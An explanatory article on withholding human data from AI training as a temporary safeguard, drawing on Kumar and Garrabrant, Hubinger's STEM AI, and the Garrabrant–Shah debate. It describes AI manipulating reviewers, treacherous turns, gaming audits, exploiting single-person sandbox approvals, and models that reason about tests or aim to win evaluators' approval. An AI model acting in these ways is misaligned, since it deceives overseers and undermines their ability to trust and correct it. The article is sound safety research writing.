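# Withholding Human Data from AI as a Temporary Safeguard

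## What does it mean to withhold human data from an AI, and what is it meant to prevent?

Withholding human data is a proposed safety measure for powerful AI systems. Developers would train a system on material such as mathematics, physics or simulated environments, and withhold the books, conversations, videos and ratings from which it could learn what people are like. The aim is to limit how well the system can predict the people who supervise it, because a system that predicts its supervisors well can mislead them more easily. AI safety researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2019, but no developer appears to have reported trying it on one of the most capable systems of its time.

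*Human data* here means text, images, recordings, feedback and records from which a system can learn how people think, behave and decide. Examples include novels, customer-service logs and thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's answers. A *human model* is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict people's judgments, reactions or behavior. It need not be a separate component, and in a modern system it would probably be spread across the same parameters that store everything else. *The restriction* is the policy of keeping human data out of an AI system's training and use. It affects the human model only indirectly, because developers choose the data but a human model forms, or fails to form, during training.

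### Where human data enters

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They run on neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a system. Developers first collect and clean the data. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as X-ray images for a medical product. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they reward outputs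 that people prefer and penalize those that people reject. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as web search, release it, and update it based on how people use it.

Human data enters at every one of these stages, so a developer who filtered only the pretraining data would leave some of it in place. Human feedback is the most direct channel, since it shows a model what its judges approve of. A search tool could also fetch a psychology textbook after training has ended. Some stages can rely less on human judgment. In mathematics and code, for example, developers can reward a model for answers they can verify as correct, rather than for answers people approve of.

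Developers usually keep something out of a model by *data filtering*, which means removing chosen material from the data before training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) contrasts filtering with methods applied after pretraining, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or trying to make it "unlearn" a skill. Those methods have to deal with a capability that already exists, while filtering is meant to keep it from forming. Withholding human data would apply filtering to the whole subject of people.

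### The argument of 2019

Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the case for withholding human data from AI in a post called *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Much safety research at the time aimed to have such a system learn what people want from what they say, do and approve. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that the available ways of finding out what people want on reflection, such as asking whether a result looks good, measure only a stand-in for it, and a system that models human approval learns that stand-in.

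In their main example, engineers have built an AGI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new town. They think the AGI is probably safe but are not sure. They run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on stranger invented cities, to see how it handles the unfamiliar. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to build the system.

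Kumar and Garrabrant thought that whether reviewers can trust a design that looks good to them depends largely on whether the system that produced it models people. If it does not, it had no means of aiming at the reviewers' approval, so their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it does, some of its effort may have gone into making the design look good. The reviewers cannot easily tell a good design from one that only looks good, because they test it with the same human judgment that the system has learned to predict.

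A small calculation with invented numbers makes the point concrete. Let half of the designs that a system might produce be good, and let reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Suppose the system can shape its bad designs to suit the reviewers, so that 60 percent of those pass. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If bad designs passed as often as good ones, it would be 0.5, the same as before the review. The reviewers are equally careful in all of these cases. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. They argue that human modeling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the process that audits them, which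 makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by working through past papers instead of studying the subject. The student's score still reflects some knowledge, but it becomes a weaker measure of that knowledge as it rises.

Reviewers have reason to fear a bad design that looks good only when it is easier to produce than a good one. That seems plausible for a transit plan, whose flaws may take years to show, but much less so for a mathematical proof that a program can check line by line. Withholding human data also would not make the audit fully independent. When engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, this selection favors whatever gets past them, even if no version of the system models people. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded this but judged the pressure weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and not inside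 the system's own search for an answer.

This reasoning is based on examples and not on experiments. Some later observations fit it loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which makes good test results less informative. But leading models are trained on human text, and without a comparable model trained without it, this observation cannot show that human data is the cause.

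Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. Engineers may well build a system slightly different from the one they intended, so every system close to the intended design should be safe too. To show what a mistake could do in a system that has detailed information about human preferences, they used a toy case in which someone gets the sign of the objective wrong and the system pursues the reverse of its goal without limit. If the goal concerned abstract puzzles, its reverse would have no particular connection to human welfare, but if the goal represented what people value, the system would work toward what they most want to avoid.

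Manipulation is the other main hazard they list. A system that went wrong might try to break into secure computers, hide what it was doing or talk its supervisors out of stopping it. A good psychological model would help it do each by predicting which mistakes people tend to make and how they would respond. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict the reaction to any message can search for one that produces the reaction it needs. They added that a system that accurately encodes human values gives outsiders something to threaten.

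Their claim about bugs was only that human modeling makes the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall risk of catastrophe. A puzzle-solving AI that sought unlimited resources could still do enormous damage to people it knew nothing about. They also worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modeling goal-directed people might produce goal-directed subsystems inside the AI, though they thought human modeling raised the second risk only slightly.

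Kumar and Garrabrant did not call for a ban in the post, and they said their arguments were not meant to be decisive. They asked for more practical work on safe systems that do without human models, since nearly all the engineering-minded safety research they knew of assumed such models from the start. They also advised developers to decide early whether to model humans, because they thought it was worth doing very well or not at all. They suggested that a system trained in a virtual environment that a program generates by rule would be less likely to model people.

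### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a more specific design called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network computes internally, to check that its computation dealt only with those problems. Restricting the data was meant to keep the system from forming a model of humans, and the inspection was meant to detect one if it formed anyway. Hubinger took his motive from Kumar and Garrabrant: a system without complex models of human behavior would be far less able to trick anyone.

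Hubinger did not think the choice of data was enough. He thought that even the best STEM AI, if pushed to the limit of performance, would probably acquire goals that set it against people, because some aims, such as gathering resources, help with almost any task. It might also build a second model without the first one's restrictions. He suggested that developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or limit such a search to the immediate step. He hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce in a system that did not model people, but this is a conjecture. The design also depends heavily on inspection tools that can detect when a network has learned a subject it was not meant to. He also doubted whether such a narrow system would be useful enough.

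### How far current practice is from this

Developers of leading models do nearly the opposite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they train on an immense number of examples from across the internet. They filter this data to remove duplicates, private information or dangerous knowledge, but most of the human writing remains.

Developers usually withhold only a narrow body of knowledge, as the best-documented case shows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning dual-use biology, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They had an existing AI model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every document the search flagged, which removed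 8.42 percent of the pretraining set. In a gentler version, a second program, trained on examples labeled by experts, reviewed the flagged documents in a later stage of training and restored nearly half of them. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology, with no observed loss elsewhere. They were small by current standards, at 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

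That method works only when a topic has its own vocabulary and makes up a small share of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering works against precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small subset of its data, but works poorly against broad tendencies such as toxic language. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained on text with toxic material removed were sometimes easier to attack.

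Almost all writing contains information about how people think. A cookbook shows what its readers find tedious, and a complaint about a late train shows how someone reasons about blame. Filtering out this information would mean removing almost everything anyone has written, so withholding it requires a different kind of system, trained from the start on other material. Specialized systems like this exist, including the protein models already mentioned, which learn from amino acid sequences, but they are far from being general reasoners. Results from filtering out narrow topics can help show how long a gap in a model's knowledge lasts, but they are only indirect evidence of whether developers could create a gap this wide.

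Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a developer's claims. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### One layer among several

Hubinger's combination of restricted data and inspection is a simple case of *defense in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its history page on defense in depth, traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which backed up their front lines with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea, and the NRC's *Defense in depth* entry calls for independent and redundant layers so that a plant never relies on only one, however robust. *AI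 Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that no known safety technique is dependable enough to use alone.

If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. That figure no longer holds if a single event can defeat both, as when a flood disables both the main pump and the spare. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. An AI system that could predict its overseers might cause one, since the same skill would help it persuade a reviewer and behave well whenever it recognized a test. On that view, withholding human data would be useful mainly for protecting other safeguards.

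Withholding human data works only while the system remains ignorant of people, and Kumar and Garrabrant saw why that might not last. Describing the transit problem requires saying something about passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Such *leakage*, information about people that reaches a system despite the restriction through seemingly unrelated data, may reveal little to a weak system. A stronger reasoner could infer more from the same data, such as why someone chose these problems out of all possible ones, what sort of creature would need the answers, and what that creature would be likely to overlook. If so, the restriction gives developers time, a *holding period* that runs from the start of training until the system can predict people well enough to defeat the restriction's purpose.

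## What is a restriction worth if it only delays the AI's understanding of people?

By 2021 Garrabrant was defending the restriction as a temporary safeguard. On February 28 of that year he discussed it with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that it deserved much effort. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019, when he and Kumar wrote that modeling people is close to manipulating them. He now worried about what an overseer could distinguish by looking inside a system. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was reasoning about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether it was modeling people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. Inspectors would therefore have some chance of detecting violations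 if the rule banned modeling people at all.

Garrabrant and Shah compared training without human data to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems learn from human experts who work with AI helpers. A system trained that way learns a lot about people, especially if they grade its reasoning as well as its answers. Without human data, a system has to learn to reason by a process closer to evolution, a long search that may settle on methods its makers do not understand. Garrabrant thought the dangers of the two approaches differed in kind, and he did not claim to know which was greater.

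Shah's view depended on how capable the system was. He thought the STEM approach carried less risk for a system somewhat smarter than people, because the system would know too little about people to have much chance of carrying out a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates until it can successfully act against its overseers. For systems far beyond human ability, he was much more afraid of the STEM version. A system with goals of its own would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. Under the alternative, developers could at least hope that human oversight had given the system the right aims by then.

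Garrabrant said that he definitely did not want to use the approach forever, and that human values would have to enter the picture at some point. "There is a sense in which it's punting the problem," he said, and Shah replied that he was fine with punting. As a concrete example, Garrabrant offered a plan that he called silly. The restricted system would help turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanning, and people would then run an enormous simulated hierarchy of human advisers. The plan illustrates what he wanted from the delay, which was for the restricted system to produce a technology that made the next step safer.

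Neither man expected the approach to work. Shah thought the human-overseen route, as a complete plan, was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the restriction, and he would not have put resources into the restriction. Garrabrant thought there was a small but not negligible chance that systems without human models could be enough to avert disaster. He considered no other plan likely to work, so he wanted researchers to keep this one open.

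### Security through obscurity

Christiano raised a more general objection a few months later, while studying systems that learn to answer questions under human supervision. Such a system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which could score just as well in training. Hiding information about people would make prediction harder, but Christiano doubted that this would push the system toward honesty. He expected information about people to leak through human artifacts, and the training answers would also teach the system how people describe the world.

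He worried more broadly about any method that is safe only if a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a learning system that keeps getting more sophisticated. He compared this with *security through obscurity*, the practice of protecting a system by concealing how it works. He strongly preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people, but allowed that he might return to hiding information if the other approaches failed.

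Security engineers have long distrusted obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. They grant that hiding a design can help, because an attacker must first work out how the system operates. But they object to making concealment the main protection instead of one measure among many, which they say is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security.

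Christiano's objection therefore works well against a developer who calls a system safe because it knows nothing about people. It is weaker against a developer who claims only that the system will know too little for some months, and who prepares the other safeguards assuming it will learn. Cryptographers routinely accept claims like the second, after asking how long a secret has to last and how fast attackers are improving.

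In *Cover time*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (1997) estimated the key length needed to protect medical messages. He assumed that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so it adds eighteen months of protection. News that a senior politician had been treated for venereal disease as a teenager could do harm for a lifetime, say seventy years, or about 47 doublings. If governments could already break 64-bit keys, protecting such a secret would take roughly 111 bits. Anderson recommended between 112 and 128.

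Anderson could make this calculation because he had a rate. Nobody has an equivalent rate for how quickly an AI system would work out what people are like, and the answer depends on several factors covered in the next section. The developers of a restricted AI are also paying for the growth in ability that shortens the time the secret lasts, whereas a hospital gains nothing when codebreakers get faster.

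Human psychology also makes a poor secret because developers cannot change it once a system has worked it out. A hospital that fears its encryption key has become too short, by contrast, can switch to a longer one for future messages. Christiano was willing to rely on some kinds of concealment. He sometimes hoped that additional AI systems could make the training process too complex for a model to reason about, and he likened this to hiding a secret key or giving the defender more computing power. Facts about people are more like the design of the cipher, since they are fixed and an adversary can recover many of them from things people have made.

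So the objection still has force against a claim about a bounded period, but as a warning that the length of the period is a guess and that developers may come to rely on that guess. Both problems affect how much the delay is worth.

### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to work out the value of a delay is to start with the *hazard rate*, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard stays at h, the chance of getting through a very short stretch of time safely is 1 minus h times the length of the stretch. Multiplying these chances over many short stretches gives exp(−h·t) as the chance of getting through t months safely. If the hazard changes partway, the exponents for the two parts add.

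Let developers run a system for D months. The hazard is h1 during a holding period of T months and h2 afterwards. For simplicity, let both clocks start together. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the D months is

1 − exp(−[h1·T + h2·(D − T)]).

The expression in square brackets is the total exposure, which is hazard multiplied by time. If the restriction would last longer than the D months, T equals D.

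The numbers in the table below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The system runs for 24 months. The hazard is 1 percent a month without the restriction and 0.2 percent a month while it is in place.

| Invented case | T (months) | h1 | h2 | Total exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | – | 1% | 0.240 | 21.3% |
| Restriction outlasts the task | 24 | 0.2% | – | 0.048 | 4.7% |
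| Restriction lasts six months, nothing else changes | 6 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.192 | 17.5% |
| Six months, used to make later operation safer | 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.102 | 9.7% |
| Six months, followed by false confidence | 6 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.246 | 21.8% |

A delay is as good as prevention when the task ends before the holding period does. A system that would reach the dangerous stage in month 30 never gets there if it designs a better battery in 24 months and then shuts down. This holds only if the danger ends with the task. If developers then train a successor on human data, they start a new period with its own hazard, which the 4.7 percent does not include.

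If the restriction ends before the task does and nothing else changes, the benefit is modest. Six months of lower hazard cut the chance from 21.3 to 17.5 percent. The benefit is also proportionally smaller when the system runs for longer. Over five years at the same rates, six months of restriction reduce the chance only from 45.1 to 42.4 percent.

The fall to 9.7 percent is much larger, but not all of it is due to the restriction. Suppose developers could have made the same improvement in six months with an unrestricted system. They would have faced a hazard of 1 percent for six months and 0.5 percent for the next eighteen, which gives 13.9 percent. The system's ignorance of people would then account for only the 4.2-point difference. It accounts for more only if the safety work depended on it, for instance because nobody would have dared to study such a capable system closely if it could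 have manipulated them.

False confidence can cancel the whole benefit. In this example, the delay breaks even at an h2 of about 1.27 percent, so the benefit is gone if the later hazard rises by a little over a quarter. Such a rise is easy to imagine. After six quiet months, developers might give the system wider access, cut back on reviewers or postpone safeguards against manipulation. Reviewers might also keep trusting their own approval after the system had learned to shape bad designs to suit them, and they would see no sign of the change in the approved designs.

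How much the use of the time matters depends partly on how long the restriction holds relative to the length of the task. With these numbers, each month it holds removes 0.8 percent of exposure, and each later month at the improved hazard removes 0.5 percent. For a 24-month task, the later improvement therefore matters more than the AI's ignorance if the restriction holds for less than about nine months. If it holds for a year or more, the ignorance matters more.

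### Where the formula is too simple

In the formula, the hazard jumps from one level to another on a single day. But Shah pointed out in the 2021 conversation that modeling people is a matter of degree, and he suggested a scale from 0 to 10. If the hazard instead climbed steadily from 0.2 to 1 percent over the first twelve months, the total exposure would be 0.192, the same as for a sudden change after six months. A slow failure is therefore no worse than a sudden one at its midpoint, as long as developers do not relax their other precautions while it is happening.

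It is harder to defend the assumption that the hazard stays steady after the holding period. Shah's very capable system would learn about people, wait for a good opportunity and then act, so it would not pose the same small danger each month. If most of the danger comes from that one transition, moving it from the first month to the seventh leaves it almost as likely to go badly, unless developers use the delay to improve the odds.

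The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used a model of this kind for a different decision, how long people alive today should want to wait before launching an AI far beyond human ability. In his model, the chance that the launch ends in disaster falls only as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense at speeds in between, nearer the slow end. The exception is when the initial risk is very high and safety work achieves almost nothing, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

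Bostrom's analysis of the losses from delay does not apply directly, because a restricted system may still do useful work and because his results also depend on how much people value much longer lives. The relation he describes between delay and progress still applies. A developer who expects a single dangerous transition should judge the restriction by the safety work it makes possible and place very little value on the delay itself.

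Garrabrant doubted that anyone could oversee a system that models people, so on his view h2 is high and better oversight will do little to reduce it. The restriction would then help mainly if the task ends in time or the system produces something that changes the situation. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, so he expected work on it to lower h2. But someone that hopeful has less reason to withhold human data, because the hazard without the restriction would also be lower.

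### What to do with the time

Developers could study the restricted system itself. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the real system, because they can probe how it fails, raise its abilities slowly and attach oversight to the network they will actually use. He pictures a very productive period of weeks to months, perhaps a year of fast but slowing progress, then several years at about the pace of earlier research. He assumed these lengths for his model and has no measurements to support them. If they are roughly right, even a short holding period could be valuable, provided it falls after the system has become capable.

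Under the restriction, developers can study only a system that does not understand people, but the system they need to make safe for the later period will. Some findings should transfer, such as whether the system gathers resources it does not need or exploits mistakes in how they set its tasks. Developers could study these behaviors with less fear that the system was faking them. They would learn much less about deception, because a system that never misled its reviewers only because it did not know how might still do so once it learned. Treating its record as evidence of good character is one likely way to arrive at the false confidence in the last row of the table.

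It seems safer to use the delay to build safeguards that do not depend on the AI's ignorance of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists several lines of research that need no model of people, including designing systems that people can interrupt safely, measuring unwanted side effects, writing formal specifications that a program can check, and limiting what the system can reach (containment). Much of this work would remain useful after the holding period and would then help to lower h2.

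A sandbox that opens when an engineer approves a request may become much less secure once the system inside can predict the engineer. Developers could use the delay to find every point where one person's decision separates the system from the outside world, then replace some of those decisions with fixed technical limits and require two people for the rest. They would have to finish before the system could exploit any single-person decisions that remained.

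The restricted system could also do some of the work. Garrabrant imagined developers turning physics questions into math problems with solutions they could check. A system without human data might similarly prove that a piece of security software has no flaws of a certain type, or find faster algorithms for inspecting neural networks. Faster inspection would help with the oversight problem that worried him. He thought that learning to distinguish a network's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about people might take twenty years of effort, so a delay of a few months would be too short unless the system greatly sped up the research. Reviewers should be able to check the results independently, since a system with no model of people may still make serious mistakes or pursue the wrong goal.

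Scientific output does not make anyone safer by itself. In the discussion after the 2021 conversation, Joe Collman objected to the idea that technical power gained from a restricted system might be enough. He said the holders of that power would still have to make the world safe, which he thought was the difficult part. In reply, Garrabrant suggested moving from an imperfect approximation of human judgment to a more faithful one that would require better computers. This suggests one way the restricted system's work could reduce the later danger, but it requires extraordinary technology, and Garrabrant offered it only as a proof of concept.

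A delay also gives other people time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a page introducing a podcast interview with her, describes these as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability, which society needs to build resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do. Toner's argument concerns people who misuse AI, not a system that escapes its developers' control, but some preparations would help with both threats, such as teaching staff at banks, laboratories and power companies to verify unusual instructions through a second channel.

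The comparison fails because people may get no warning. In Toner's case, everyone learns from the first demonstration of a capability that they have limited time to prepare. A system that has just learned to predict its overseers may give no such demonstration, so people outside the laboratory might not know that they were running out of time.

Delay can also make matters worse. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire, and several apply to the restriction. Box-ticking could crowd out work that reduces real risks. Less careful developers could carry on elsewhere, so the formula would cover only one system while the hazard from the others continued undiminished. If nothing goes wrong, people may also conclude that the warnings were mistaken and resist precautions later, when they are needed more. The restricted project poses a further danger, because developers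 who spend the holding period making the system more capable may both raise h2 and shorten T.

Pretraining also uses up part of the holding period. If it takes three months of a six-month period, developers would have only about three months to study the finished system, have it do research and act on the results. They could prepare containment and train reviewers during pretraining, but they would have to plan that work before they knew how long the restriction would last.

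## What would end the period in which the restriction holds?

The calculations above assumed that the length of the holding period, T, was known. In practice, T would depend on how information about people reaches the system, and there are five likely routes. The system could infer this information from traces in the permitted data. It could also get the information during use, from prompts, documents or a search tool. Rewards and corrections could convey it during training. Another AI system, trained on human text, could supply it. Or the developers could lift the restriction. Any one of these would end the period, so T is the time until the first one happens.

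Nobody appears to have measured how soon anything that could end this period would happen in a capable system trained without human data. The evidence consists of arguments, some small simulations, and observations of models trained on human text.

### What counts as knowing about people

A system might work out that somebody made its puzzles and chose them for a purpose, but knowing that people exist would be of little use for deceiving them. To predict people in general, it would need to know much more, such as that they get tired, skim long documents and trust a confident tone. To predict a particular overseer, it would need to know, for example, that the engineer on the night shift approves routine requests without opening the attachments.

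These stages might be years or days apart, and they need not come in that order. A system whose designs always go to the same reviewer may learn that she rejects any transit plan with more than two transfers, while knowing nothing else about people. Her approval would then be weaker evidence that a design is good. Persuading her to open the sandbox would probably require some idea of how people behave in general, because she has never faced that decision before.

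General knowledge of people also makes it much easier to learn about one person. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of possibilities. Twenty verdicts that each halved the list would pick out one type of reviewer from about a million (2^20). But the system would need general knowledge of people to make the list. Without that knowledge, the twenty verdicts would show little more than which designs had passed.

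When the period ends depends on why the developers wanted the restriction. If they want reviewers to be able to trust their own approval, it ends when the system can predict those reviewers. Garrabrant's 2021 argument is stricter. He wanted inspectors to look for any reasoning about people, so his rule would fail as soon as the system began to form a model of humans, even a poor one.

In the discussion after the 2021 conversation, a participant raised a case that none of these stages covers. A system might reason about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals, and attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning scary, though less so than reasoning about people. He was unsure whether a system could do very powerful work without reasoning about agents. Shah thought developers who took this approach should probably exclude general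 reasoning about agents too.

### Traces in the permitted data

During training, a model tends to keep whatever improves its predictions, which sometimes includes facts about the people who made the data. Suppose developers train it on mathematics problems that teachers wrote. Many will have tidy answers, because the teachers wanted students to be able to check their work. A model that learns to expect 6 more often than 6.0317 has learned one of the teachers' habits, although no text described it. Other permitted data would contain similar traces. Decimal notation suits people because they have ten fingers to count on. Program code contains names and comments in human languages, and even without them, a thirty-second timeout hints at how long somebody is willing to wait. A telescope's logs may show that nobody touches the controls on two days out of every seven. It is unclear how useful a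 picture of people a system could assemble from such hints.

Small simulations show that preferences can sometimes be inferred from the state of a place. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) wanted robots to respect wishes that nobody had written down. (The first author is the Rohin Shah of the 2021 conversation.) They reasoned that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In simple test environments, their algorithm used this to infer which side effects a robot should avoid and how people wanted things organized.

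*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains the method using a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. The algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state, then adds up how likely those pasts would be if people had a given preference:

P(state | preference) = the sum of P(past | preference) over all pasts that end in that state.

Suppose someone has crossed a room ten times and the carpet is untouched. If she didn't care about the carpet and was equally likely to step on it or go around it each time, the chance of leaving it untouched is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 percent. If she tried to avoid it and slipped up once in a hundred crossings, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. A robot that began by thinking these two explanations equally likely should now be about 99.9 percent sure that she avoids the carpet, although it has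 never seen her.

The robot in this invented example already knows that someone lives there, that she walks, and that her actions reflect what she wants. A restricted system would have to come up with those hypotheses itself, and a wrong one could badly mislead it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) compared computer models with human judges who inferred an agent's preferences from its choices. The judges did not assume that the agent valued most what it chose most often. Models that allowed for more realistic decision-making made more accurate inferences, so a system that expected people to choose perfectly would misread them.

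The system would learn faster from the traces people left in its data as its reasoning improved and as the permitted data came closer to everyday life. Plans for chairs, keyboards and hospitals reveal much more about human bodies and habits than theorems do. Developers could slow this learning by having a program generate the data, so that only the few people who wrote the program left traces. A system that learns Go by playing against itself, for example, sees almost nothing that people made except the rules. If many different kinds of maker would have left the same traces, no amount of reasoning could establish which kind it was.

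### Contact during use

An AI system keeps receiving information after it is finished. A request for a bridge design reveals that somebody wants to cross a river. The operators reveal more through their wording, their follow-up questions and the answers they challenge, and much of that information is about the operators themselves.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) formalizes a related problem. A robot receives an instruction that it could carry out in several ways, such as "Prepare an apple", along with a few recordings of earlier behavior. It looks for the preference that is most probable given the recordings, the instruction and its surroundings, and acts on it. Each recording may contain several regularities, so the robot has to compare recordings to infer which preference matters. The robot is predicting a particular user from a few examples, but it already understands instructions in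 English, so it starts with knowledge that a restricted system would lack.

With a search tool, the system could read about people directly, without having to infer anything. The holding period might then end by the first session in which the system had a use for that information. Developers could do much to prevent this by leaving out the search tool, accepting problems only in a formal notation and keeping free text away from the system.

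Developers could also erase the system's memory between sessions. What a model reads during use normally leaves its parameters unchanged, so the system would have to start learning about people again. Erasing its memory would not remove what it had learned from traces of human data in its training data. But developers may be tempted to train the next version on records of use, which would make this temporary knowledge permanent. Rotating the operators would make each one harder to predict but would show the system a wider sample of people. The next section describes measurements of how quickly models recover other kinds of withheld knowledge.

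### Rewards and corrections

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a reward as evidence about the person who gives it. Someone who can respond to a robot's action with +1 or −1 is choosing between two options, and her choice reveals something about what she wants. It also reflects how she judges, including what she overlooks, so a system that learns from her rewards learns from her judgment as well as her wants.

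How much an AI system learns about people from their feedback depends on whether they grade its results or the process that produced them. In the 2021 conversation, Shah guessed that for a system that does physics, grading the process instead of the results would multiply the information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a system that does sales or marketing, grading the process might add only 1 percent, because the task already involves people so heavily.

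Some observations of ordinary models suggest that feedback can teach a system to win its judges' approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

A better-known result comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. In September 2025 they reported on an experimental training run that was part of the development of OpenAI's model o3. They gave early and late versions of the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be such a test rose from 2 percent early in the run to 20.6 percent late in the run.

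OpenAI gave more detail in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The rise in mentions of alignment tests came during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, and the run included no alignment exercises. On tests of its abilities, the model never mentioned alignment tests at any point in the run. But on both alignment and ability tests, it reasoned more often about how somebody might grade or monitor its answer. In one case, it speculated that an AI judge might be scoring how believable its answer was. This broader habit also became more common during more recent training runs.

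In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described a related result from a smaller training run. The researchers removed every example in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but this awareness still increased as training went on. A restriction on human data could fail in the same way.

Even so, the rise from 2 to 20.6 percent is only indirect evidence that rewards could teach a restricted system about people. The model had already learned from human text, which is full of exams, inspections and articles about testing AI, so the rewards may only have brought out what it knew. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found some support for this. Each of the six openly available models they examined had an internal signal that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. In the Olmo models,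 which they compared at successive stages of training, the signal was already present after pretraining on human text. It became clearer during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then stayed about the same.

The models' written answers followed a different pattern. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 6.1 percent at the final stage, though most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Models can therefore write about tests more often without getting much better at telling tests from ordinary use. The 20.6 percent figure counts only what the model wrote.

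A model can also suspect that it is being tested without being able to predict its testers well. Bengio and colleagues list situational awareness, which includes knowing that one is being tested, separately from theory of mind, the ability to infer people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. Hobbhahn described an OpenAI model that would not accept a scenario about its successor because it was sure that the next model had to be GPT-5. The testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistaken belief.

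Later work has not settled how common or important this awareness is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls situational awareness "highly contested". *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19 percent of hazardous single-turn tasks with visible reasoning, but most of these signs came from one model. Its effect on behavior is also uncertain. Hobbhahn reported that deleting a model's reasoning about being tested made covert behavior more common, and that inserting such reasoning made it less common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work on open models in which similar changes had at most small effects on their answers. None of these studies involved a model that began without human data and learned about people through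 rewards.

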